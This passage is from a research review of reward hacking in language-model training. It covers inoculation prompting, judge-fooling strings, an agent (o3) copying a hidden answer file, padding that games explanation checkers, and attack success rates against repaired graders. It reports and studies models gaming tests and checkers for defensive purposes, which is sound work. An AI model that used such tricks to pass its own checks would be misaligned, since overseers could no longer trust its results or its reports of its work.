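| Please hack whenever possible, because it helps us understand our training environments | Helping the developers |
| The only goal is to pass the grading script, and the task description is just a guide | Doing the task as set |
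| Language models have been observed to do these things in training | Left open |
| These hacks are undesirable, so solve the problems normally | Disobeying an instruction |
| Only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks | Acting like a dangerous AI |

The code and the reward can be the same in every row. But in the first row, a model that cheats is following instructions, so training can reinforce the cheat without reinforcing disobedience. In the last row, rewarding a cheat reinforces behaviour that the prompt has linked to dangerous AI. A firm warning against cheating could therefore backfire in training if the checker keeps rewarding cheats it misses.

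MacDiarmid and colleagues' result supports this explanation because the amount of cheating hardly changed. If cheating alone had caused the misconduct, the misconduct should have continued under the new instruction. Højmark and colleagues similarly describe the effect as narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what they reward.

Inoculation prompting does not fix the flawed scoring, and a model that has learned to hack with permission may also hack without it. It may also behave well only in situations that don't resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues, whom Højmark and colleagues cite on this risk, warn in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common remedies can hide misconduct that still appears when something in the context triggers it. A test that leaves out the trigger would miss it. Redwood Research is more hopeful and suggests that inoculation can help a model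 with well-meaning motives earn almost as much reward as a reward-seeking one.

### Correct labels and the wrong lesson

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can avoid these problems by making sure that training never rewards a cheat. They gave a model a prompt that encouraged it to hack and collected its answers to programming tasks. They discarded every answer that contained a hack, then trained the model to reproduce the remaining answers, including the reasoning, without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

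The model hacked more after this training than before, even on tasks similar to those it had trained on. Every final answer in the training data was honest, so mislabelled outcomes cannot explain the increase. But the reasoning before those answers included more discussion of hacking than usual. Training on this reasoning taught the model to think about hacks, and when it later considered one, it sometimes used it.

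Azarbal and colleagues' procedure is almost the reverse of inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to cheat during training, so it has less need to develop a general tendency to cheat in order to produce the rewarded answers. Azarbal and colleagues removed the encouragement to hack before training, so the model learned to reason about hacking without being asked.

The model was trained to imitate answers that the researchers had deliberately obtained with a bad prompt. The result shows that a checker can judge every final answer correctly and still let through reasoning that makes a model more likely to cheat. It does not show that accurate rewards usually increase cheating, and in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, preventing the hacks also prevented the wider misconduct.

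## What better checking can fix

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from a rewarded cheat, but the checker still rewards the cheat. Improving the checker is more direct, and a much more accurate checker does give a better-behaved agent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

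Smaller differences in a checker's accuracy are a poor guide to how well it works in training. xVerify, a model that compares answers with a key, is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it to set the reward added only 0.8 points. In another study, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models. Accuracy tests count every mistake equally, but the effect on training depends on which mistakes the model can exploit, so a remedy has to suit the kind of error.

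### Correcting for random errors

A developer who knows how often a checker errs can adjust the training signal and leave the checker alone. With a as the false positive rate, b as the false negative rate and J = 1 − a − b, as before, replacing each score r by

(r − a)/J

gives correct responses an average of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, an accepted response counts as about 1.14 and a rejected one as about −0.29. The corrected scores are right only on average, and dividing by a small J also magnifies chance variation.

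GRPO would cancel this correction, because its advantages stay the same when every score is shifted or rescaled in the same way. The methods Gupta and Joshi review therefore correct the advantages instead of the scores.

A second version needs only b. It can weight each accepted response by b and each rejected one by −(1 − b). Correct responses then average zero and wrong ones average −J, so training discourages wrong answers and, on average, neither encourages nor discourages correct ones. Developers can estimate b during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of an answer matcher's rejections. In an experiment where the matcher rejected correct answers in certain formats, this correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gain over an uncorrected matcher was smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points. Another study, which used reward models,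 found gains of up to 6.7 points.

Both versions assume that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass. They treat every accepted response alike, so an answer containing "python" would still score higher than an honest failed attempt under Egashira and colleagues' flawed checker. Nobody has tested either version against a checker error that a model could exploit. The second version also failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied, and only rechecking the key helped.

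### A second opinion on rejected answers

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so one remedy that takes little extra compute is to have a model recheck the rejections. The second checker described earlier, which added about 2.6 points, was TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that makes each training step only 6% longer. A similar combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

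The second checker can add false positives of its own. If a matcher never accepts a wrong answer, but the model that rechecks its rejections accepts 10% of wrong answers, the combination also accepts 10%. Gupta and Joshi note that the TinyV study did not report this rate. A developer who adds a second checker could therefore remove false negatives, which mostly slow learning, but introduce false positives that the model being trained can exploit.

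### Retraining a judge on the tricks that fool it

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tried to repair a judge that accepted empty answers. They searched automatically for short strings that judges wrongly marked as correct. They fine-tuned the judge, Qwen3-30B, on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers to accept and half wrong answers to reject, including strings from the search. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, ten times with each version of the judge.

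| Result | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accepted errors per run, out of 8,000 responses | 655 | 42 |
| Median accepted errors per run | 168 | 40 |
| Accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| All responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs with at least 200 accepted errors | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A few very bad runs inflate the first mean, but the median also fell by three quarters. On grade-school problems, the number of runs with at least 200 accepted errors fell from three to none. The model improved much less than the judge, with correct responses rising by 3.6 percentage points. In two of the ten runs on the harder problems, its responses still shrank to fewer than 30 words.

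Li, Wu and Liu then repeated the search and found 3,954 new strings. At least one of them fooled the retrained Qwen3-30B judge on 10.25% of questions, compared with 0.42% for an earlier set of strings that the judge had not trained on. Across the retrained judges, the rate ranged from 8.75% to 31%. A question counts as a failure if any of the thousands of strings succeeds, so any single string works less often than these figures suggest. Variety in the retraining examples mattered more than their number. For the judge at 31%, giving equal weight to nine kinds of trick lowered the rate to 12.25%.

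A judge that resisted known tricks could still fail when used for training. One specialised judge accepted the original strings on fewer than 4% of questions, but all five training runs against it collapsed. When a response broke off before giving an answer, this judge sometimes supplied one itself and approved the response.

### Securing an agent's workspace

Agents have more ways to cheat than chatbots do, because the files that grade their work may be on the same computer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as searching server logs and building data pipelines. In the ordinary version, as in many public benchmarks, the agent could access the grading scripts and other files it did not need. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found an answer file that the instructions never mentioned and copied from it.

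The hardened version hid such files, protected the grading code, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). With the answer file gone, o3 solved the task honestly. Because the agents were already trained, the experiment shows that they had fewer exploits available, not that they had become more honest.

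Developers can also search for weaknesses in a checker before training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses *fuzzing*, a software-testing method in which a program generates many awkward inputs to find ones that another program mishandles. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers, generated many kinds of wrong answers, and gave each answer to both a faulty checker and a stricter one. Answers that only the faulty checker accepts show what needs fixing.

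The faulty arithmetic checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it took the first number it found. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28. Checking for contradictory answers caught none of those 28, but comparing the numbers exactly caught them all. For code, ignoring printed text and adding hidden tests reduced accepted errors from 55 in 100 to none.

However, accepting no wrong commands does not prove that a checker works. A standard tool for checking structured commands accepted none of 80 wrong ones, but only because it could not read any of them. Ray trained no language model, and the faults were planted, so the results show only that fuzzing can find the kinds of mistake a tester thinks to generate.

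### One model attacks and another repairs

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate both finding and fixing exploitable flaws in checkers. One agent, the attacker, tries to pass a task's checker without doing the task, and a second changes the checker to block the exploit. A third then attempts the task honestly to confirm that the new checker still accepts real solutions. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or reaches a limit. The attacker can read the checker's code, which is meant to make up for the attacker being weaker than future agents.

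The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash for the attacks and repairs, and tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the success rate of published exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, it fell only from 50% to 39%. The difference may be because KernelBench tasks share one checker, while each Terminal Bench task has its own tests. For KernelBench, the researchers replaced the third agent with a single known solution to save computation, and the repairs then also blocked a legitimate way of writing programs.

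In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first moved the checker to a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files. They then ran a similar loop with GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Type of attempt that passed | Original checker | After isolation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
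| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack based on published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack that can read the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation stopped most published exploits but did little against an attacker that could read the code. Even after repeated repairs, such attacks succeeded 40% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Repairing each checker only once worked less well. When the researchers did this using up to 15 collected attacks per task, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, 83.3% of Opus 5's attacks with access to the code succeeded. The researchers had told these models to cheat, so the rates measure how secure the checkers are, not how often an ordinary agent would cheat.

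Neither study trained a model on the repaired tasks, but *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents in changing environments, describes a repair made during training. On search tasks, an agent learned to write outputs that overwhelmed the model judge. Adding a general check on output style prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments.

### Auditing a checker before training

These methods find flaws but do not show how much harm each flaw would do in training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tried to predict that harm on a task where software can compute the true reward exactly.

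In this task, an access policy allows or blocks an AI agent's request according to ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. A language model receives the request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. A set of features is *sufficient* if their values settle the decision whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if dropping any feature would make it insufficient.

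The true reward combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal set. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites, using whichever set gives the highest share. The reward is

2PR/(P + R),

less penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, which gives a true reward of about 0.55. A checker that asked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave it 1.00, since adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

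The researchers degraded the exact checker in seven ways. Before training, they tested each version on explanations that were complete, partial, padded with irrelevant features or otherwise flawed. This audit measured how often a checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each version. To track the true reward, which started at 0.731, the exact checker scored every response without affecting the training. Where the table gives two results for one setting, they come from separate runs.

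| Checker | Prefers the worse explanation | Average score | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | Correct | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 45% | Too high | 0.71 |
| Checks only that cited features are sufficient | 21% | Too high | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 19% | Too high | 0.69 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 19% | Too low | 0.68, 0.65 |
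| Treats similar features as the same | 4% | Slightly too high | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 7% | Too low | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Uses a language model to identify citations | 9% | Too low | 0.87 |

With the second and third flawed checkers, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. It learned almost nothing from the one that checked only the stated decision, because every response in a group got the same score in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading led to muddled explanations. The last three checkers did little or no harm.

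The checker with the missing rule is the clearest evidence against judging checkers by the accuracy of their scores. In one run it reported a reward of 0.62 when the true figure was 0.88, but the model learned as well as it did with the exact checker. GRPO and similar methods compare responses within a group, so a checker with inaccurate scores can still train the model well if it ranks the responses in roughly the right order.

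The paper fits the loss of true reward, compared with exact checking, to

loss ≈ β × s × u,

where s is how often the checker prefers the worse explanation and u is the share of training steps in which scores differed within the group. The fitted β was 1.81 for checkers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For one run with the sufficiency checker, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20.

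The researchers fitted the formula after seeing these results, and its numbers did not hold in a second implementation. The sufficiency checker reduced performance by between 0.02 and 0.10 there, compared with 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Checkers that scored too high still did more damage for the same values of s and u. The audit can therefore flag a dangerous checker, but it cannot predict how much harm the checker will do.

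The researchers informally expected the model to exploit the language model judge, because the judge gave high scores early in training. The audit suggested it would not, and was right, though only in a single run. A developer in another field would need trusted scores for the test explanations, and would include padded examples only if they thought of padding.

### When the checker is right but incomplete

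Sometimes the checker makes no mistakes but still passes a poor reply. Benchmarks of instruction following often take an ordinary request and add a requirement that a program can test. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a request scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program correctly passed this reply, which scored 2.00 for quality.

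A more accurate program would not help, because it does not check the response against the request. A second judge could assess quality, but it would add computation and errors of its own. The researchers' method, CALIF, instead uses the average log-probability per token, ℓ, that the starting model assigns to a response when given the request without the added requirements. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt with and without the requirements. The ℓ values of these two answers, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, normally set the lower and upper limits of a range.

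| Value of ℓ for a new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | The program's score |
| Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | The program's score, plus 0.1 if that score is positive |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

The upper limit is necessary because rewarding probability without one taught models to repeat phrases, which makes text very predictable. GRPO can magnify this small bonus. If four responses all meet the requirements and two of them fall within the range, the scores are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the bonus, all four advantages would be zero.

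The researchers trained three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, two of them both with and without written reasoning. These are the averages over the five settings.

| Training | Requirements met (out of 100) | Response quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Program's score alone | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but lost more than half of the gain in meeting requirements. On three other benchmarks, it beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the program's score alone did so in 14. The method assumes the starting model already answers the request reasonably well. Like a KL penalty, it may also discourage good answers that the starting model would be unlikely to give.

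### Which remedies researchers have tested in training

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. In one of these, Wu and Tang changed the training update and left the checker as it was. They identified a pattern in Phi-4-mini's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of responses that showed it strongly. Cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

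| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for known error rates | Random errors, and rejections based on format | Two studies |
| Second opinion on rejections | Correct answers that a matcher rejects | Gains of 2 to 3 points |
| Retrained judge | Exploitable false positives | One small model for the retrained judge, on two sets of problems |
| Hardened graders | Exploits by agents | None; tested on 13 finished models |
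| Fuzzing | Mostly planted faults | Simple search programs only |
| Attack-and-repair loops | Deliberate attacks | None; tested with finished models |
| CALIF | Qualities that the checker ignores | Three models in five settings |

No remedy has been shown to handle random, patterned and exploitable errors together.

### Flaws that survive the repairs

One objection is that patching known flaws selects for unknown ones. Once a checker blocks every trick its testers know, the only tricks training can still reward are the ones they missed. Some tricks do remain after repairs. New strings fooled retrained judges, and informed attacks still worked on repaired checkers.

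A remaining flaw in a grader does harm only if the model finds it. No run against the retrained Qwen3-30B judge collapsed, although a deliberate search could still fool that judge. Removing the easy tricks also gives honest answers time to become common, which makes it harder for a rarer trick to take over. But longer training and greater capability both make a model more likely to find a rare trick. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless graders keep developing along with the models.

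The objection also affects how developers should test a repair, because an attack that guided the repair reveals little about the flaws that remain. Zeng and colleagues therefore kept the published exploits out of their repair process, and they used stronger models for the final attacks.

### Mistakes in the reference judge

The trusted judge in these experiments can be wrong. Li, Wu and Liu counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, which can mark a wrong solution as correct. Zeng and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to confirm that a successful attack was really a cheat, and Yoon and colleagues used the same model for their main quality ratings. Using more judges may not help much if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

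Even an exact reference can mislead if it reduces behaviour to one number. When *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested its models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest average score, 0.78, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for models trained with the exact checker. The differences were within the margin of error, but the score did not reveal the padding. Measuring recall and precision separately did, because the padded explanations cited nearly all the relevant material but also a lot that was irrelevant.

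Researchers can still use an imperfect reference to tell which of two checkers is better if its errors are much the same for both trained models. The comparison fails if one model has learned to make the mistakes that the reference misses. Correcting a model with audits, or alternating a flawed checker with a trusted one, carries the same risk. Researchers can reduce it by choosing a reference that was not used in training and makes different kinds of mistakes from the checker. For example, people could read a sample of the programs that passed a test suite.
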